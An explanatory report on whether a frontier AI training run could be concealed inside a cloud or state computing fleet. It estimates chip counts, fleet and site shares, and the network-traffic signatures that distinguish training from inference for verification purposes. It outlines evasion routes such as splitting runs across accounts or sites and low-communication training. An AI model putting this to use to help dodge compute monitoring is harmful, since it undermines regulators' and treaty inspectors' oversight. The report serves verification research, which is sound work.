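# Could a frontier AI training run be hidden inside a large cloud or state computing fleet?

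## Training runs, inference and cloud fleets

A training run is the long computation that sets a large AI model's weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its output. A frontier run is among the largest of its time and uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, for weeks or months. The biggest owners of such chips are a few cloud companies and some states, which operate them as fleets that run many jobs for many users at once.

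Several schemes for governing AI depend on someone outside the developer knowing when a frontier run takes place. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report any run above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government (Rahman and Tajdari 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Researchers have also proposed international agreements that would monitor or prohibit runs above a set size. A developer who wanted to escape such a rule would have a reason to hide a run, and a large fleet full of other work looks like a good place to hide it. Could a frontier run pass unnoticed there, and who could notice it?

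### Chips, operations and clusters

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known families. Most of these calculations multiply or add numbers held in large tables, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run.

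Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts commonly use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. At that speed, one chip would take about 3,200 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Because fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, analysts measure their size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

Each machine holds several accelerators, often eight. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, define a cluster as a group of linked machines that can work on a job together, and a data centre as the facility that houses clusters and supplies what they need to run. The fast links between chips and between machines are called the interconnect. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents a tool for modelling AI infrastructure, gives the set-up behind the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 as 2,048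 machines with eight H100s each, or 16,384 chips. A fleet is all the AI chips that one company or state body operates, across all its sites.

### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle a very large number of times. Each cycle, or step, has four parts.

1. **Forward pass.** The chips run a batch of examples, such as passages of text, through the model and compare its predictions with the text that actually follows. The outcome is one number, the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were.
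2. **Backward pass.** The chips work back through the model from the loss and calculate, for every weight, how a small change in it would raise or lower the loss. The full list of these values is the gradient. Rahman and Tajdari put the cost of a backward pass at about twice the FLOP of a forward pass, so that a step costs around three forward passes.
3. **Gradient synchronisation.** Developers run many copies of the model side by side, each on its own share of the batch, and each copy arrives at a different gradient. The copies exchange and average them. With N copies the shared gradient is g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N.
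4. **Weight update.** Every copy changes its weights by the same rule, in its simplest form w_new = w_old − η·g, where η is a small number that sets the size of the change. The rules in practical use also keep a running record of past gradients for every weight.

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers also split each copy into pieces. They may divide the tables of a single layer among the chips of one machine, or assign successive layers to different groups of machines. The chips holding these pieces must exchange partial results throughout the forward and backward passes, and the copies must still exchange gradients.

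In conventional training, all copies of the model synchronise at every step, and none can start the next step until synchronisation has finished. Thousands of machines must therefore keep the same pace, and the links between them become a bottleneck. When Google trained its PaLM language model on 6,144 TPUs in two blocks of 3,072, the main communication bottleneck was the exchange of gradients across the slower network between the blocks, according to *MLSYSIM*. The same run shows why FLOP counts can differ. The chips ran at 57.8% of their peak speed, but the arithmetic the model strictly required accounted for only 46.2% of peak. Part of the difference arose because the chips discarded intermediate results of the forward pass to save memory, then recalculated them for the backward pass. Counting operations at the chips would have given a total about a quarter higher than calculating it from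 the model's design.

### Answering a request

Inference, which means running a finished model, uses only the forward pass. A chatbot's model first processes the user's prompt, then produces the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with another forward pass for each token. Each token takes little arithmetic, but the chip has to read the model's weights from memory every time, so memory speed limits how fast the model can reply. *MLSYSIM* cites published measurements of 40 to 50 milliseconds per token for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights on H100 hardware.

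Inference computes no gradients, so separate copies of a model have none to average. An operator can run one copy in Virginia and another in Singapore, each serving its own users. Inference also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a GPU's electrical activity from outside and found training especially recognisable by its weight update, a phase that plain inference lacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a monitor inside the chip might distinguish training from other work by detecting repeated changes to values in memory, and that this could be feasible in under three years. The report rejects numerical precision as a clue because developers have trained large models at low precision, even though training supposedly needs higher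 precision than inference.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed features that should distinguish frontier training: tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant use of their computing power, regular patterns of communication between machines, and little traffic with the outside world. Reinforcement learning has already made the last feature less reliable. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference. One test in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), which describes a more efficient way to send updated weights between groups of chips, used 64 H100s for training and 64 to generate answers.

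The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor trained its coding model. At every training step, Cursor uploaded the changed weights to shared cloud storage, and inference clusters in the United States and Europe fetched them. The changes came to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights, and the clusters needed no direct link to the machines that did the training. An inspector at one of the inference sites would have found chips generating text and receiving new weights at short intervals, but no backward pass.

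*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. The distinction still seems sound for a single chip, which either computes gradients or does not, but it describes a whole training run less well because some of the run's chips may do only inference.

### How a fleet is divided

Hyperscalers, the few companies with very large data-centre fleets around the world, rent chips to outside customers (their tenants), run inference for their own products, and supply their researchers with chips for experiments and training. Most of what they disclose about the share going to each use comes from calls with investors.

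In January 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company allocates new GPUs first to the growing use of its Copilot assistants, then to research and product development, and finally to customers of Azure, its cloud business. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received every GPU that came online in the previous two quarters. At Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said she expected just over half of the company's machine-learning computing power in 2026 to go to its Cloud business. The rest would go to frontier models at Google DeepMind, services such as search and advertising, and smaller ventures such as Waymo. Google Cloud also sells access to Google's own Gemini models, so not all of its share is rented out as chips.

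Outsiders cannot tell from these plans and rough shares which chips do what. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that in July 2026 Microsoft did not update its figure for the split between its own services and its biggest customers. The split also shifts. Microsoft's executives call their data-centre assets "fungible", meaning that the same equipment can serve the company's products, its customers or its research, as CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reported in 2025. A year later the chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company can "dynamically allocate" its fleet's capacity, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On the same call he said that Microsoft had just completed the main training of its own model, MAI-Base-2. At such a company, it is ordinary for a block of chips to move from answering requests to training.

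Training by tenants is just as common. Some tenants are frontier developers. OpenAI has long trained on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic has partnerships with Amazon and Google. Hood said that GPU contracts with some of Microsoft's largest customers cover the entire useful life of the chips. University groups, start-ups and companies that adapt existing models to their own data train at smaller scales. Heim and colleagues divide the life of a model into design, training, enhancement and deployment. The first three involve forward and backward passes, at very different scales.

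A large fleet runs many training jobs, nearly all of them lawful. To find an undisclosed frontier run, investigators must establish how much computation a job used, whether jobs that look separate belong together, and whether the developer has told the authorities what the rules require. Records of rented chips are of little use by themselves, because a customer can use the same chips for one large run, several small ones or answering requests. But investigators can use the records to calculate an upper limit on the computation in any single run, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use. For most customers, that limit is far below frontier scale.

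The remaining customers must still be classified carefully. Heim and colleagues point out that academic classifiers identified types of AI job with 95% accuracy, but that a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, because each false alarm could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Three situations

How hard a run is to hide depends on who hides it and from whom, because that decides who holds the evidence.

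**A tenant hides a run from the provider.** A developer rents chips and passes its training off as something else, or spreads it over several accounts or providers so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. According to Rahman and Tajdari, such a tenant controls its own software but not the machine's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine among customers) or the hardware. The provider holds nearly all the records. Heim and colleagues interviewed commercial providers, read their privacy policies, and sorted those records by whether providers already collect them and whether a customer could distort them.

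| Record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data | Type of hardware rented, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster readings | Power, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine readings | Use of the chips and their memory | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
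| Contents of the job | Code, training data | No, by design | The question does not arise |

The provider cannot see the contents of a job or what the tenant does elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises inspectors to assume that jobs from many apparently unrelated customers could all belong to one actor.

**The owner of the fleet hides a run from outsiders.** In this case the owner holds every record in the table, controls the machines' software and job schedule, and can book the run as internal research. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers' duties to cover companies that supply computing power only to themselves, so that nobody escapes by labelling a run as internal. A regulator or treaty inspector depends on what the owner hands over, on what staff disclose and on instruments of its own. Rahman and Tajdari's monitoring method uses readings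 that Nvidia chips already produce, but it works against an owner only if the chips have protections that stop the owner from switching off or falsifying those readings.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an outside inspector's task into checking that declared work is what the operator claims and ruling out undeclared work, whether in known or secret data centres. A run hidden inside a large cloud fleet is undeclared work in a known data centre, so the inspector has to account for what the chips have been doing but does not have to find the building. The paper counts any use of thousands of high-end chips over several months as large-scale, even when the chips are at different sites. It also notes that a violator could combine some unaccounted capacity in known data centres with some in hidden ones.

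**A state could hide a training run in a network that it operates or directs.** The main example is China's national integrated computing network, a government programme to link data centres across the country. Many separate operators may hold the records, which makes complete secrecy harder. But the state can order them to keep silent, and the domestic regulator that might have caught a private company answers to the same government. Foreign governments must then rely on inspections that the state agrees to, their own intelligence services and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider intelligence work the one approach that a state might pursue without the other side's consent, and rate its effectiveness as unclear. They also rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, because it depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are.

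## How much of a fleet a frontier training run occupies

The more of a fleet's chips a hidden training run uses, the less other work remains to conceal it and the fewer chips are left for customers or colleagues. The number of chips needed depends on the amount of computation in the run, the speed of the chips and the time available.

### Counting the chips

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

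Peak speed is the rate on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that rate used for arithmetic the model strictly requires. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips.

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a developer did a run of that size in 100 days on H100s, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation.

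1. 100 days contain 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.
2. In that time one H100 completes 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹ useful FLOP.
3. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 3.0 × 10²¹ gives about 165,000 chips.

The count rises in proportion to the size of the run and falls in proportion to its length.

| Size of run | H100s for 100 days | H100s for 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (the former US reporting threshold) | 33,000 | 17,000 |
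| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 165,000 | 83,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (hypothetical) | 1.65 million | 830,000 |

A developer who can wait twice as long needs half the chips, although a longer job also gives the provider more time to notice it. Lawful developers also substitute time for chips, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

Utilisation is the least certain input. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The Grok 4-sized run would need about 386,000 chips at 15% utilisation and about 125,000 at the 46% that Google's PaLM run achieved. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, which is equivalent to 102,500 chips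 for 100 days and implies a utilisation of about 56%. Epoch warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that its own FLOP and chip-time estimates carry significant uncertainty. A plausible range for such a run is therefore about 100,000 to 390,000 chips over 100 days.

Reinforcement learning increases the number of chips needed. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of only 5% to 20% for this stage, because it consists largely of inference, and the simulation in their appendix uses an even lower range. If half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP came from reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would need about 372,000 chips for 100 days. Many of those chips would only be generating attempts at tasks and could be at another site, as Cursor's were.

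Newer chips are faster, so an inspector would count fewer machines than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one Nvidia GB200 as 2.53 H100s. At that rate, 65,000 GB200s, or about 900 racks of 72, could do the work of the 165,000 H100s.

### The size of runs in 2026

There appears to be no public estimate of the FLOP used to train any closed model released in 2026, and the estimates for earlier closed models are weak. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, and it labels its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". As of July 2026, it listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

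The hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP is an extrapolation. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach ten times Grok 4's size about 17 months after Grok 4, around the end of 2026. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models after early 2025 are limited, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers have kept to the trend or fallen behind it.

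### The fleets

Epoch AI tracks who owns AI chips separately from who uses them, because some of the biggest users, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost none. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

The table compares the main fleets at the end of 2025 with runs of three sizes, each lasting 100 days at 35% utilisation.

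| Fleet, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Share for 10²⁶ FLOP | Share for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Share for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, owned | 5.0 million (4.3–5.9 million) | 0.7% | 3.3% | 33% |
| Microsoft, owned | about 2.7 million (rough) | 1.2% | 6% | 61% |
| Meta, owned | 2.3 million (1.9–2.8 million) | 1.4% | 7% | 72% |
| Amazon, owned | about 2.1 million (rough) | 1.6% | 8% | 79% |
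| Oracle, owned | about 0.9 million (rough) | 4% | 18% | more than the fleet |
| OpenAI, rented | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2 million) | 1.9% | 9.5% | 95% |
| Anthropic, rented | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7 million) | 2.8% | 14% | more than the fleet |
| All Chinese companies, owned | about 1 million, without smuggled chips | 3.3% | 17% | more than the total |

The rows do not add up to a world total because OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips also count in the fleets of the companies that rent to them.

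The rough figures come from multiplying companies' shares of Nvidia's data-centre sales by Nvidia's total sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates gives Microsoft a share of about 21%, Amazon about 9% in 2025, and Oracle 7% to 8% in 2025 and less in earlier years. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Amazon's row also includes 1.4 million of its own Trainium2 chips, each worth about two-thirds of an H100. The rough figures are probably a little low, because the five hyperscalers' rows add up to about 13 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch's estimate that they hold 71% of the 20 million sold worldwide implies about 14 million.

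OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch divided that power among Nvidia's chip generations according to Nvidia's sales mix, then converted each generation into H100-equivalents. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Across Epoch's interval for OpenAI's chip count, the 5 × 10²⁶ run takes between 8% and 13% of the company's chips.

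Google and Meta own more chips than they have running, because chips are installed weeks or months after they are sold. Allowing for this delay, Epoch estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation and Meta had 1.7 million. The same run would occupy about 5% of Google's working fleet and 10% of Meta's.

H100-equivalents are an approximate unit. Epoch AI converts chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the formula above uses the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half as high. This distorts the comparison for any chip whose 16-bit speed is not also half its 8-bit speed. The unit also ignores memory and networking. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

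China's total of just over 5% of the world's AI computing power covers chips owned by companies based in mainland China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states that this does not mean government ownership. The total excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, as well as smuggled Nvidia chips, which Epoch estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Adding the smuggled chips would lower the 5 × 10²⁶ run's share from about 17% to between 6% and 13%. Many companies hold the chips in the total, so it is an upper limit on what China could gather for one run, and no single Chinese operator has a fleet of that size.

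Epoch's ownership estimates have no separate category for publicly owned systems elsewhere. The closest match is what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which accounted for 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. The customers were mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Governments promote these projects, but Epoch notes that corporations usually own them. Even 15% of everything Nvidia had ever sold would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, spread over several countries and many owners. A run the size of Grok 4's would probably be hard to hide in a single government programme of this kind, because it would take up a large part of the programme's computing capacity.

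### How quickly the share falls

As fleets grow, a training run of fixed size takes up a smaller share of them each year. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A run that needs 165,000 would have exceeded OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023, but would have taken 43% of it at the end of 2024 and 9.5% at the end of 2025.

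The number of chips required once limited the training runs that developers would attempt openly. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch researcher Josh You estimated that OpenAI then had around 500,000 GPUs and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. He said that using about half of the company's chips for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments. A concealed run of that size would have forced the same choice, and users would have noticed slower service or stricter limits. For the end of 2025, the formula gives about 331,000 H100-equivalents for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, or 19% of OpenAI's capacity.

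The end-of-2025 figures are already out of date. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, included a November 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Another estimate from that month was that Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, had shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, twelve times what the Grok 4-sized run needs.

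It is less clear whether a *frontier* run is becoming easier to hide, because the largest runs may be growing too. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year. If both trends had continued, a frontier run would have kept a roughly constant or slightly rising share of the fleet. The share is certain to fall only for a run of fixed size, which matters to a regulator whose threshold is a fixed number of FLOP.

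### The research that surrounds a final run

A developer uses its chips for research as well as for serving users and training its next model. Before the final run, which produces the model the developer releases, its researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' research computing spending went to final runs.

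| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and the figures for their spending come from their listing documents. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, since companies pay for a run months before the release. They divided each model's FLOP, mostly taken from Epoch's database, by the chips' effective speed to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Because utilisation and prices were uncertain, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. The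 OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch estimate of around $500 million for the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Its estimated training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and the middle estimate makes up about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo.

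The shares also measure cost, and a dollar spent on research buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training. Experiments fail, are held up by other experiments and leave chips idle, whereas developers work hard to keep the chips in a final run busy. The final runs therefore probably accounted for a larger share of the FLOP than of the cost.

Denain and Wu counted only final runs for released models, so a large model that OpenAI trained but kept to itself would fall under the other 90% of its research spending. That 90% therefore matters more to someone looking for a secret run. Denain and Wu think all three companies probably released their largest models, or built unreleased commercial ones by adding a little training to the same base, but company accounts alone are not enough to confirm this.

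An owner who records a hidden run as research also has to hide it among the research chips, which are only part of the fleet. Epoch estimates that OpenAI devoted about half of its 2025 computing budget to research and development, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. The 165,000-chip run would take 18% of that. Annual averages understate the share of chips a run occupies while it lasts. A run that used a tenth of a company's research computing for the year and finished in 100 days would occupy more than a third of the research chips during those days.

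### Why the cluster matters more than the fleet

A conventional training run synchronises its chips at every step, which requires a fast network between them, so a developer cannot assemble one from idle chips scattered across a fleet. A fleet with 10% of its chips free, spread over forty data centres, may have no room for such a run. The largest cluster, or at most the largest building or campus, limits the size of a conventional run.

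Meta owned over 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, according to Epoch. Its largest single cluster, which Meta said it would use for frontier models, had 100,000 H100s, about 15% of the company's computing power at the time. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 H100s. That was less than 5% of what Meta owned, but about a third of the largest cluster if the run took place there.

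Individual sites are much smaller than the fleets they belong to. The table compares Epoch's estimates for five sites with the run that needs 165,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days.

| Site | Chip owner and main user | Date | H100-equivalents | Share for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceX; rented to Anthropic since May 2026 | End of 2025 | 276,000 | 60% |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Amazon; Anthropic | End of 2025 | 470,000 | 35% |
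| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle; OpenAI | March 2026 | 510,000 | 32% |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX; several users | Mid-2026 | about 1.1 million | 15% |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | November 2026 | 81,000 | twice the site |

The share of OpenAI's chips that the run occupies depends heavily on which chips are counted. The run takes 9.5% of all the chips OpenAI rents, 18% of those it devotes to research and 32% of its Abilene site. Even the Abilene figure may make the run look easier to hide than it is, because the buildings on a campus do not necessarily share one fast network.

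Colossus 1, xAI's largest site in early 2025, held about 200,000 chips of the H100 generation. The 246 million H100-hours that Epoch attributes to Grok 4 would have kept all of them busy for 51 days, or half of them for more than three months, so staff there could not have mistaken the run for a minor job.

The biggest sites also offer less mixed work to hide a run among than the size of their owners' fleets suggests. Epoch presumes that Anthropic is the only or predominant user of the Indiana campus, and Anthropic also rents the whole of Colossus 1. At such a site, nearly all the work belongs to one customer, so a training run can hide only among that customer's own inference and research. The provider's harder task is to tell these kinds of work apart. Colossus 2 is more mixed. SpaceX uses part of it, Anthropic rents part, and Google agreed to rent 110,000 SpaceX GPUs from October 2026.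 Epoch estimates that Google's lease is equivalent to around 280,000 H100s, more than enough for the whole Grok 4-sized run.

In China, the size of individual clusters limits a training run more than total national compute does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures that the Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2. At 35% utilisation, the whole site would need about 204 days to complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, leaving no capacity for anyone else. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 41% of the site for 100 days. A larger secret run would have to use several sites at once, which has drawbacks and leaves traces of its own.

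However, a training run at a fixed compute threshold takes up a shrinking share of even a single site. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives that figure per month, based on Epoch's estimates of GPT-4's training compute and the capacity of the world's largest data centre in December 2025. Epoch expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. At Colossus 2, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP already needs only about 3% of the chips for 100 days. Enforcing a limit at that level would mean finding a job that occupies a small part of one building.

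## Network traffic between machines

A training run that needs only 3% of the chips at Colossus 2 still sends its gradients over the site operator's cables and switches. Separate copies of a finished model exchange no gradients, so network traffic is one of the clearest differences between training and inference, although some recent ways of serving large models also use the fast links heavily.

### The bandwidth arithmetic

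AI data centres usually have two networks. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes a frontend network, which carries training data, saved copies of the model, logs and management traffic, from a backend network, which links the accelerators working on one job. Gradients travel over the backend.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much traffic training and inference each need, using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, as its example. The study was supervised by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

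For training, the calculation has three steps.

1. Each weight has one gradient value of two bytes, so a full gradient takes 671 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.34 terabytes (TB).
2. At every training step, each copy of the model sends that amount and receives as much, 2.68 TB in all.
3. With one training step every 10 seconds, a copy's traffic averages about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, or 270 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

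For inference, it has two.

1. One chip processes at most roughly 10,000 tokens per second, so a unit of 72 chips processes 720,000.
2. At two bytes per token, the unit exchanges about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second with the outside, or 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s).

Training needs about 190,000 times as much traffic. The length of a training step is the least certain input, but it hardly affects the conclusion, because the ratio would still be about 31,000 with one-minute steps.

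The gradients also travel in bursts. If each of the unit's 72 chips has a link of 400 gigabits per second (Gbps), the unit can send 3.6 TB per second, enough to send its gradient in about 0.4 seconds. For most of a 10-second step, the links would carry only the partial results that chips within the same copy of the model send each other.

### Traffic in large training clusters

In 2024, Meta and Alibaba both published detailed accounts of the network traffic between machines during AI training. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao et al., 2024) describes a backend network that Meta built only for training. It carried few flows (streams of data between two endpoints), and these followed repetitive, predictable patterns. The flows started and stopped within milliseconds, and each could use a network card's full bandwidth. In jobs of 128 GPUs, each GPU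 averaged four to fifteen connections, depending on the operation.

In *Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models*, Alibaba cloud engineers Zhai, Cao and colleagues reported the same differences between training clusters and general cloud computing.

| | General cloud computing | Training a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flows | Millions | A few dozen connections per GPU |
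| Speed | Usually below 20% of the network card's capacity | Bursts of up to 400 Gbps, the card's full capacity |
| Timing | Continuous | Periodic, in step with the training cycle |

@Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, an engineering conference abstract, gives 10 Gbps as an upper figure for a typical flow in general cloud computing. Both Alibaba accounts compare training with the mixed workloads of an ordinary cloud. That contrast would help a provider find a training job among web servers, but a hidden run would sit among other AI jobs. Alibaba's separation of training and inference traffic is more relevant. Each machine had one network card for the frontend network, which carried inference traffic, and eight for the backend, which was reserved for training, so heavy backend traffic meant training.

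Alibaba's network, HPN, linked up to 15,000 GPUs in one block, or pod. Zhai and colleagues wrote that no single job at the time needed more than 10,000. A run the size of Grok 4's, on 165,000 H100s, would fill eleven pods. Alibaba gave the links between pods far less capacity than those within them, at a ratio of 15 to 1, so gradients passing between pods would compete for the network's scarcest capacity. Network staff could easily identify any customer whose traffic filled those links for months.

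Jobs within a pod can also slow one another. When Alibaba's engineers ran a 64-GPU language model beside a smaller job that shared the same switches, each of the language model's training steps slowed from 1.53 to 1.70 seconds. In some production clusters, 36.3% of jobs, using 51% of the GPUs, experienced such interference at some point. A hidden run would slow nearby jobs in the same way, but slowdowns were so common that one more would hardly raise suspicion.

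A very large training run appears on the network as many exchanges within overlapping groups of chips. Gangidi and colleagues explain that developers divide a model along several dimensions at once, so even a job on tens of thousands of GPUs involves at most hundreds of them in any single exchange. To measure the run, an investigator has to connect these groups. An investigator who mistook each group for a separate job could take a frontier run for many modest ones.

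Later evidence suggests that newer networks show the same pattern as those of 2024. AMD's *Comparative Analysis of Scale-Out RoCE Network Traffic Patterns and Loads* reviewed other people's published accounts up to November 2025 and found large, bursty flows in the training of GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2, Llama 3 and Grok 4, although their developers used different network hardware. AMD has a commercial interest, since it sells equipment for such clusters. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a design for AI data-centre networks, also treats training traffic as deterministic, unlike the uniform, random traffic of older data centres.

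### The July 2026 test

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the distinction on only two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by one 100 Gbps Ethernet link. A monitoring program on each machine recorded network counters every 15 seconds, and the researchers averaged the readings over five minutes.

The ordinary training runs adapted two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 3.7B, to new text. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The inference runs summarised text with Llama 2 70B, generated images with Stable Diffusion XL and made five-second videos with Wan2.2. Llama 3.1 8B was also trained with a low-communication method, in which two machines each trained alone for 500 steps before combining their results.

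| Job | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s, sustained |
| Low-communication training | None for long periods, then spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s, with brief spikes |
| Image generation | Bursts of up to about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with longer gaps between bursts than for images |

In one comparison, training averaged about 1 GB/s, roughly 100,000 times the 10 KB/s for text inference. This matches the arithmetic for DeepSeek-R1, but partly by luck. The text and image services received only about one request every two seconds, far fewer than a busy commercial service would. The models, chips and network were also much smaller and slower than those of a frontier run.

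Image generation came closest to training in its network traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put its bursts about one order of magnitude below training levels, but their figures, 700 KB/s for image generation and 2 GB/s for training, differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. Video generation took more computation per request, so the machines sent results less often.

Low-communication training cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Its spikes were still at least 15,000 times the average traffic rate of text inference, and a simple alarm detected them. Training DeepSeek-R1 on the same schedule, with one exchange every 500 steps, would average about 540 MB/s, about 370 times the traffic of the 72-chip inference unit. More advanced methods reduce traffic further, but how well they work at frontier scale is a separate question.

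### A cap on bandwidth

The experiment aimed to test a rule as well as a detector. The rule limits a group of chips to sending very little data outside the group, so the chips can answer requests but cannot take part efficiently in a large training run. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed it in 2024 under the name "Fixed Set". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a low-bandwidth link to everything else.

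Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s) between machines. They use 1 MB/s as a hard cap. Without a hard cap, an alarm would flag sustained traffic above 1 MB/s or a total above 2 GB in an hour. The hourly total would catch short bursts that readings taken 15 seconds apart can miss. At 1 MB/s, sending the gradients of a single training step for one copy of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than 15 days.

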